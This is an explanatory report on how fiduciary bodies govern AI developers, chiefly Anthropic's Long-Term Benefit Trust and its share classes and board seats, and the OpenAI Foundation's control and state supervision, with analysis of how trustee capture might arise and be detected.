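# Capture of the fiduciary trusts that govern AI developers, and the legal tools for detecting it

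## What it means to govern an AI developer through a trust, and what capture is

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, raise money from investors as other companies do, but each leaves much of the control over its board of directors to a separate body with a legal duty to a public purpose. At Anthropic that body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at OpenAI it is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. This arrangement is meant to give someone other than investors a say when profit and safety conflict. It depends on a handful of people staying loyal to that purpose, and the loss of that loyalty is usually called capture.

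### Trusts, trustees and boards

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds property or powers for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. For example, a woman who wants to leave an apartment building to two young grandchildren might transfer it to a friend, who collects the rent, pays for repairs and spends what remains on the children's schooling. The friend is the trustee and the children are the beneficiaries. The friend legally owns the building but may not treat it as her own, because a trustee has a fiduciary duty, which is the legal duty of loyalty and care that comes with power over another's affairs. She would breach the duty of loyalty by renting an apartment to her son at half the market price, and the duty of care by failing to maintain the roof. If she breaches either duty, the grandchildren, or an adult acting for them, can take her to court.

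The trustees of a purpose trust work toward a stated purpose, and there are no named beneficiaries who could sue them. The textbook example is a trust for the upkeep of a grave. Someone else, called the enforcer, therefore needs the right to go to court when the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed it, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, the development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and with the interests of the people its conduct affects.

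Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes this balancing as a requirement. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the corporate form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and Israel knew of no way for the public to sue over a failure to pursue the mission. The two descriptions are compatible because directors must consider the public benefit, but this structure doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Since the right to sue a corporation's directors belongs to stockholders, a board that gave safety very little weight would face little legal risk from the public.

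The Trust is supposed to supply the missing pressure by electing directors. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors. The directors choose, oversee and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the managers who decide, for example, when a new AI model is ready for release. Whoever can elect and remove a majority of the directors therefore has influence over the decisions made below them without giving an order. A director who knows that the trustees can replace her has a reason to consider how they would view a hurried release.

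The Trust's influence over Anthropic is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the Trust no power to dismiss the chief executive directly. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, and directors have legal duties and opinions of their own. A trustee can therefore fail the Trust's purpose quietly, by re-electing a compliant director year after year.

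### Why AI developers adopted these structures

Advanced AI is expensive to build. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its public offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Investors expect a return on sums that large, and a company's normal governance arrangements exist to get them one. Anthropic listed these arrangements when it introduced the Trust in 2023: stockholders elect and remove directors and can sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock.

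Anthropic's objection to a board that answers to investors alone rests on externalities, the costs or benefits of a transaction that fall on people who took no part in it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the neighbors of a polluting factory cannot, and neither could the public if an AI system contributed to a national security disaster. Anthropic argues that the public does worse under such a board as these costs grow, and it expected that AI's might be larger than any before.

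Israel told TIME that a developer earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it before release. Every extra month of testing costs investors money and mostly protects other people. Anthropic also said in 2023 that its commercial and safety aims rarely conflict in daily business, since research on the most capable models needs revenue from commercial success. It wanted the Trust for extreme events and did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

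Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, finds that the leading AI companies all treat AI as too important for purely corporate incentives, but concludes that they all end up putting financial interest first. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, see a danger to investors. They use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed individuals who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. In their view, a company that takes billions from profit-seeking investors and then lets guardians decide how much profit to give up has a built-in conflict.

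The members of Anthropic's trust have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special share, Class T, that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, and have some say over one of the trust's seats.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and has since turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's own directors are not trustees in the strict sense, but they have a fiduciary duty to serve the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

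### Capture, and the directions it can take

Capture is a lasting state in which people bound to a public purpose use their powers, or decline to use them, to serve themselves or others instead of the public that the purpose is meant to benefit. One bad vote under pressure is not capture. Declining to act may be the most common form among trustees whose main power is to remove directors, since a captured trustee need only leave the directors in place.

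Most people who think of capture have investors in mind. At Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace its work for safety's sake and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. That promise covers the company's conduct, but trustees whose friends, employers or favorite charities had grown rich on the stock could give in to business pressure even if the chief executive did not.

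Capture by founders is harder to notice, because founders usually wrote the mission. Anthropic's offering documents describe its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That may well be accurate, but a trustee who fully accepts it will feel that deferring to the founders is the same as serving the mission, even when the two conflict.

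A state can also benefit from capture. Governments buy AI systems, regulate the companies that make them, and appoint people to public office. A trustee who hopes to become an ambassador has a reason to keep quiet when the defense ministry wants a safeguard removed.

Lastly, trustees may steer the developer toward their own causes. A longtime campaigner against nuclear power might use the trust's board seats to stop the developer from buying electricity from reactors, and sincerely describe this as a benefit to humanity. Critics of mission guardians usually say they will do too little because founders, investors and employees with stock will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept this criticism and add that guardians may also do too much, since they answer to nobody with money at stake, and may harm both the mission and the investors.

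Measures that guard against one kind of capture can make another kind easier. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) draw on their experience as members of the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. They argue for overseers whose decisions bind the company, whose funding the company cannot claw back, and who control their own membership. Each of these would protect trustees from investors and founders, but would also protect a group of trustees who had started to pursue a private cause, because nobody outside the group could easily stop them.

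### Four things that look like capture

A captured trust and a loyal one can look the same from outside for years, with neither removing a director or publishing a complaint. Several explanations other than capture, some of them innocent, could account for this inaction, and a charge of capture is weak until someone has ruled them out.

Honest agreement with management can look like capture from the outside. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that its testers consider borderline. The trustees read the results, hire an outside expert who finds two faults, make sure the engineers repair them, and then support the release. The public learns only that the trustees did not object. These trustees differ from captured ones in what they would have done if the expert had found something worse. Because that never happened, records of what they asked for and read are about the only evidence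 of the difference. Anthropic designed its Trust for rare and extreme events, so long quiet periods are what one would expect if it worked.

Weak legal powers are another explanation. Suppose trustees vote out a director for blocking a safety review, but the charter lets the holders of 85% of the stock cancel the decision, and they do. The trustees are loyal but have been overruled. Lawyers call such a rule a supermajority override, and Anthropic has had one, known as a "failsafe", since 2023. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the Trust's details were public, argues that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reports, citing the 2026 filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

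Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Reiter on mission guardians, called the Trust's authority "watered down" by the changes before the listing. Fried added, in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), that the changes did not fundamentally alter the company's governance. All of these criticisms concern the Trust's design, and none is evidence that any trustee is disloyal. But the two problems can become hard to tell apart. Trustees who expect to lose every dispute may stop objecting, and after some years it becomes unclear whether they have given up or now side with the company.

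A trustee may also fail to act out of incompetence. For example, a trustee with no background in computer security might read a report that an intruder has copied part of a model, mistake it for a routine outage and tell no one. Even if the company's managers are relieved, the trustee did not intend to help them. The lapse may breach the duty of care, but it does not breach the duty of loyalty, and better advisers would fix the problem. A long run of mistakes that all favored the same party would be reason to investigate further.

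The last explanation is that the whole organization drifts gradually. A developer might test every model for three months before release, then cut the period to ten weeks when a rival appears, later to six, and after some years to two. By then the engineers who remember the three months have left, and newer staff, who own stock, consider two weeks thorough. The trustees, appointed along the way, agree. Nobody has betrayed anything, but the company's practice has moved far from its purpose.

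*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a bidder can offer a high price for a public company because it plans to drop the company's social commitments. Small stockholders sell even if they would prefer to keep the commitments, because each knows that one vote will not decide the outcome. Boards foresee such bids and drop the commitments themselves to keep the stock price up and bidders away. The chapter argues that at AI developers the pressure comes less from ordinary stockholders than from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits.

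The events at OpenAI in November 2023 fit that argument. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Two of the directors who had voted for the dismissal then resigned. They had used their powers against investors' interests, so it would be wrong to call them captured. The campaign instead changed who sat on the board.

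Drift and capture can make each other worse, since a captured trust no longer slows the drift, and a company that has drifted far enough will tend to suggest like-minded trustees. The two still need different remedies, because replacing one disloyal trustee may end a capture, but even an entirely new set of trustees would do little about a testing period that the whole staff now considers normal.

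### Why disloyalty is hard to prove

The friend who rented an apartment to her son at half price is easy to catch, because a court can compare the rent with the market rate and calculate what the grandchildren lost. Courts have no such benchmark for "the long-term benefit of humanity." Trustees who support a hurried release can argue that a careful developer must stay ahead of careless ones, that revenue pays for safety research, and that sick people will get new medicines sooner. Anthropic itself has made versions of the first two arguments, and they may be right. Trustees who held the same model back for a year could cite the same purpose just as easily. Because almost any decision fits that purpose, including one made to please an investor, only the trustee's motive separates loyalty from disloyalty.

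Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* quotes experts who also noticed how much room the filings leave Anthropic to decide what counts as a benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Trustees who then accepted a large loss for the company's investors would be hard to suspect of serving those investors. But such cases may be very rare, and the trustees may settle them in private.

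Nor is there anyone in the grandchildren's position. Humanity cannot sue, and a member of the public who believes the trustees have abandoned their purpose is not a beneficiary with a right to see the accounts. Under the original Trust agreement, Morley and colleagues explain, the company could enforce the Trust, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. They have good reason to sue trustees who sacrifice profit to a private cause, but much less reason to sue trustees who have become too friendly to the company or its stockholders, because they would benefit.

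## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is built

Anthropic began planning the Trust in 2021, the year the company was founded. Documents from its first large funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company used the time in between to look for weaknesses in the plan and turn the committee into a trust. It changed the arrangement again before its stock market listing in November 2026. The trustees now need a board committee's consent for one of the directors they choose, and the co-founders have their special share.

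In the 2023 design, the Trust's Class T stock let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and finally three. Each step followed a set period or a set amount of fundraising, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The company saw the structure as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes before the stakes rose. It also believed that a young company works best when it has few people to consult. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the founders that summer as "ceding control of their corporate board" to a team of experts.

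Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In an online comment later that year, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the Trust had elected a majority of the board as promised and answered "Kinda", which is fair given the new share structure.

### How people become trustees

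The Trust has five seats for the people who make its decisions. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them as administrative trustee. Its powers are narrow and, according to Morley and colleagues, exist to keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. They were Jason Matheny, head of the policy research institute RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. After that, the sitting trustees were to elect new ones. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

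The trustees do not have to follow the advice they get, but because they must ask for it, the company learns about every candidate before the appointment. Suppose the trustees want to appoint a scientist who has publicly criticized Anthropic's safety testing. The chief executive can argue against her, and trustees who value good relations with the company may quietly choose someone else.

Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers re-evaluate them often. Stockholders, regulators and the public take no part in that evaluation. If a simple majority of trustees can fill a seat, three who agree can decline to renew a dissenter and choose a more congenial replacement. Three loyal trustees could use the same power to replace a colleague who had grown too close to the company. Short terms therefore help whichever side already has three votes, and if three trustees were captured, the others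 would find it hard to reverse the capture from inside.

Shah still chairs the Trust. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had joined. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience of how economies react to disruption.

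thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not like one for AI safety. The four names above bear this out to some extent, since none of them made a career in technical safety research, as Christiano did. A central banker or a judge may be better than a researcher at assessing directors, which is most of the job. But trustees without technical training depend more on what the company shows them and on the experts they can consult.

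### What the trustees may know

A separate agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. That wording seems broad enough to cover the results of a safety test, the minutes of a meeting about a model's release, or an engineer's time to explain either.

The company may refuse a request from the trustees for certain purposes. Morley and colleagues give two examples: protecting confidential customer information, and avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and manifestly greater than the benefit to the Trust. A request for medical records that a hospital had entered into Claude would fall under the first exception. A request to repeat six months of experiments to settle a minor question might fall under the second. The word "manifestly" favors the trustees in a close case, but the company decides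 whether to hand over the material, and trustees who disagree would have to challenge the refusal.

Trustees can use their right to ask for information only if they know what to ask about, and a trustee who has never heard of a canceled safety test will not ask about it. Anthropic's charter partly makes up for this by requiring the company to notify the Trust before certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. If the board planned a merger, for example, the trustees might learn of it in time to question or replace the directors they had elected. They could not veto the merger, because the charter entitles them only to notice.

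These are the terms that the company and its lawyers described in 2023, and later amendments may have narrowed or widened them.

### Five classes of stock

Ordinary stock gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Before it listed, Anthropic split these rights among five classes of stock that combine them differently. The table draws on accounts of the prospectus in NDTV Profit, thezvi and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

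| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% on general matters, including elections of directors outside Class T | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds a single share | Election and removal of the Class T directors, and generally nothing else | No |
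| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

Two of Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N shares, which they cannot vote. The shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the partners can sell at full value. They may still have influence through their contracts.

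The founders exercise their control through Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority's decision applies to the whole share. Protos points out that any four of the seven can therefore control 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often described as a co-founder, is not a member.

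UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports from the prospectus that the founders' 50.1% of the votes does not depend on their economic stake and will not be diluted. In many other founder-led companies, the founders hold stock with ten votes per share, and their control shrinks as they sell or as the company issues more stock.

The founders' economic stake is much smaller. Financial Express lists about 243 million Class A shares for each founder, or 1.7 billion in all, including some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, some shares he only votes on others' behalf. At the offering price of $83, those shares come to about 9% of Anthropic, which is worth about $1.5 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

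Public stockholders will have "zero voice in how the company is run", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). On general matters this is nearly true, because one share would outvote all Class A holders combined. Class A votes could matter if the founders split evenly. After one departure, Founder LLC would have six members, and a three-to-three split would leave no majority to direct its vote.

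A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. The Class F share begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Each member gains power as membership shrinks, since controlling the vote takes three members out of five but only two out of three. Because successors also count, the share could outlast the careers of all seven founders.

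### The board, seat by seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and news reports differ on how many the Trust fills. In September, Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, reported from a draft of the filing that the Trust would elect four directors and that Class F and Class A stockholders would together elect three. In November, the Associated Press, in a story carried by Boston 25 News, reported three directors for the Trust and three for the other stockholders. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must agree to that director's appointment or removal.

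The prospectus calls the directors elected by the Trust "Class T directors", and NDTV Profit reports that they make up a majority of the board's authorized seats. A majority of seven is at least four, so the seventh seat must be a Class T seat. thezvi also counts the Class T directors as a majority, but calls one of their seats "trickier" than the rest. The Reuters and Associated Press counts fit the same board because Reuters counted every Class T seat, while the Associated Press separated out the one that the Trust cannot fill alone. The Trust nominally has four seats but fully controls only three, one short of a majority.

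Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that stockholders elect, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. In September, Anthropic had not yet named the third stockholder-elected director. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director.

The Associated Press expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Stock exchanges normally require a listed company to fill that committee with independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. At Anthropic that holder is the Trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore legally allows a founder to sit on the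 committee that can reject the Trust's fourth director.

### If the committee refuses

Suppose the seventh board seat is empty and the trustees nominate a former nuclear safety regulator who wants longer testing before each release. The committee can refuse the nominee, and can also refuse the next person the trustees propose. As the Associated Press describes the rule, the trustees cannot override a refusal, and the committee cannot install its own candidate. While the seat is empty, the board has six members, three from each side.

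Under Delaware law a board resolution needs a majority of the directors present, so a tie defeats it unless the charter gives someone a casting vote. An empty seat that produces a tie therefore favors the founders in a dispute about safety. Managers can go on training and releasing models under the approvals they already have, but directors who wanted to order a delay or dismiss the chief executive would lack the fourth vote they needed.

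Anthropic's need for money would give the Trust's side some leverage, because a company usually needs its board's approval to issue stock or merge, and the Trust's three directors could withhold it. Anthropic can afford to wait for a while, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before its public offering. But by thezvi's estimate, it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing and will need to raise more.

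The committee can also protect a director who already holds the seat. Suppose the seventh director has sided with the founders on every close vote, and the trustees want to remove her. They need the committee's consent, and a committee that likes her votes has no reason to give it. The founders cannot easily remove her either, since the Trust elects and removes Class T directors. She may be the most secure person on the board, which could make her independent of both sides or free to favor whichever she prefers.

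The first person to hold the seventh board seat could determine whether the founders keep their veto. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so unless Anthropic's charter fixes who sits on the nominating committee, a seventh director who sided with the Trust's other three directors could help them change the committee's membership and end the veto.

Open refusals will probably be rare, because trustees who expect one will look for a candidate the committee already likes. Outsiders will then see only a smooth appointment. Some investors may welcome such a rule, because it would also leave trustees who wanted to use the company for a private cause one director short. It lessens Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who do too much but adds to the worry about guardians who do too little.

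### What became of the override

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could agree with the stockholders to change the Trust's powers. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also agree on a change with the directors alone. The only other way was the supermajority override. The same rules covered the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company, so nobody could get around a protection in one document by rewriting another.

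The supermajority needed for the override rose as the Trust gained seats, because Anthropic expected that over time it would have less need to correct the experiment and the stakes would be higher. The two accounts from 2023 gave no percentages, which was a main complaint of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, partly answered that complaint. Its writer obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and thought the voting thresholds were the only moderately important news in it.

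Under those rules, the trustees and directors could no longer change the Trust on their own once it had its majority, in April 2026 at the latest. After that, any material change to its rights needed stockholder approval, whether or not the trustees agreed. This matters for the consent rule for the seventh seat, which was not in the 2023 design. Stockholders may have imposed it over the trustees' objections, or the trustees may have agreed to share a power they had held alone, in which case it would be worth knowing what they got in return.

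On thezvi's reading, the override that survived the listing is the one that founders and employees can use together. Employees presumably take part through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. thezvi adds that employees hold Class E almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The size of the majority the two groups need depends on the new charter.

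Morley and colleagues presented the original override as a protection for stockholders against the trustees. The new one protects public investors less, because they cannot outvote the founders on general matters and have no Class E shares. It poses little threat to a trustee who has the support of the founders and staff, even if she angers pension funds.

The OpenAI staff who campaigned for Sam Altman's return in 2023 had no formal vote and had to rely on threats and persuasion. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of a popular chief executive and loyal employees would have a legal procedure to follow against a trustee who angered them. The link to charitable pledges may favor employees who care about more than their own wealth, but they would still have an interest in the share price, since the charities they have chosen get more when the stock rises.

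The override can influence trustees even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose they are considering replacing two directors over a rushed release. If they believe the founders and staff would respond by stripping the Trust of its powers, they may decide to wait for a worse case, and then do the same next time.

### What the Trust cannot do

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, and a company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that it could not remove the president or any other employee either, even after gaining its full powers (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The Trust generally has no vote on a merger or a stockholder proposal. It also cannot sell its share, so an investor could not buy its power over the board.

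Working through the directors could fail too. Suppose the trustees concluded that the chief executive had hidden a serious safety failure. They could urge the Class T directors to vote for dismissal, and could replace three of them if they refused. That would give the trustees three votes, but they would still need a fourth from either the seventh director or one of the directors whom Founder LLC elects, two of whom are the chief executive and his sister. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority".

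People have long disagreed about how far these limits protect Anthropic from a crisis like OpenAI's. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that in November 2023 Israel, the company's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there. Hadfield was right about the law, because a board majority can dismiss the chief executive at either company. The consent rule for the seventh seat has since made Israel's answer more plausible.

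### If the founders' share or the Trust's share ends

Once two or fewer founders or successors remain in Founder LLC, a transition period begins, and the Class F share eventually expires along with Class E. Ordinary stockholders would then presumably decide the three seats that Founder LLC now decides, and the founders and employees who can together overrule the Trust would lose their special shares. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point.

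KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving a three-year term and one group facing election each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. With seven seats, the groups might have two, two and three members, so even a bidder who won every open seat would need two annual elections to gain a majority.

Staggered board terms could also weaken the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. If that rule applied to the Class T directors, the trustees could not replace a director at will and would lose much of their influence between elections. A charter can override the default, so the outcome would depend on the wording of the Trust's right of removal.

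The Trust's share could also end, or pass to someone with no duty to the mission. Anthropic says it planned for such cases to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but there would be no trustees to replace them if they gave that purpose almost no weight.

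## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and who supervises it

Anthropic's Trust relies mainly on the company and its stockholders for enforcement, but the OpenAI Foundation has been a Delaware charity since 2015, so state attorneys general supervise it on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have questioned and subpoenaed OpenAI since 2024, and California sued it in November 2026. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power by firing chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

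### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

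On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no example. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Investors spent the weekend pressing the directors to change their minds. On Sunday night the directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Many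 of the signers held stakes in OpenAI's future profits, and a planned share sale valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion would have let them turn some into cash.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, joined him. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left. Altman regained a seat in March 2024.

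The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded that the old board had the discretion to dismiss the chief executive, and that it did so because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. But the board could not make employees work for his successor. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so the staff could have moved to Microsoft at once. Microsoft already had a license to much of OpenAI's technology, and could have rebuilt a large part of the company under a board with no charitable duty.

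According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a company whose work endangers people, but the argument is weaker when the same researchers would continue the same work elsewhere. A director could therefore have given in out of loyalty to the mission.

The threat to leave was also unusually strong in 2023 because the board had dismissed the person the staff most wanted to keep, had given them no evidence, and a rich employer was ready to hire everyone. Employees would have much less reason to resign over a two-month delay to one model.

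### What the Foundation controls since 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation. In October both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring. Jennings published her conditions in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), and Bonta's office signed a separate agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025).

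The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares. The stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees fully control only three of seven seats. The Foundation can also remove directors, but both states' documents apply the word "sole" only to appointments, which leaves open whether another group of stockholders could remove a director too.

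The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new stock with a vote on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give that stock up. A disloyal board could therefore end the Foundation's control as well as fail to use it.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, and Microsoft holds 27%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation's power over the board does not depend on the size of this stake, but its grant budget does, so a release that raises the company's value also makes the charity richer.

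On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. On everything else, they do the ordinary balancing required of a public benefit corporation's directors. The reach of the stricter rule therefore depends on what counts as a safety issue, which neither state's document defines. If the directors must choose between hiring forty more testers and renting more computing power, they could treat the choice as a safety issue or a budget issue, and they could consider profit only if they treated it as a budget issue.

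The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive. He therefore gets by default much of what Anthropic's trustees would have to ask for.

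### Two boards with mostly the same members

Delaware's conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not also serve on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts exactly two such directors among the Foundation's 11. The other is Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Two finance executives who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

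If Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace company directors who had rushed a release, they would need six of 11 votes. At least four would have to come from the nine Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board, and who would be judging decisions they had helped to make.

The overlap has advantages, since a director who sits on both boards knows the company's business well, and two separate boards might spend months fighting each other. But the November 2023 board could dismiss Altman as chief executive partly because half its members did not work for OpenAI and had no seat on a separate company board to protect. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was at least an attempt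 to do so, though a second attempt seems less likely with the present overlap.

California addresses the conflict through annual training, in which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers remind directors who sit on both boards that their duty is to the mission. This may help a director who is confused about her duties, but it will do little to change the behavior of one who understands them and prefers a higher share price.

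The California agreement does not require the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, although *OpenAI Report Card* also claims that it does. It does require the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. A committee that lacked engineers could get them this way if the directors asked.

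Even some opponents of the restructuring thought the attorneys general had achieved a lot. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and describes the result as a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### How an attorney general supervises a charity

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot go to court themselves, so the law has the state attorney general act for them. In OpenAI's case, Jennings's office identifies the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's statute makes its attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts, holding charities to their founding documents and protecting their assets. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the Foundation does.

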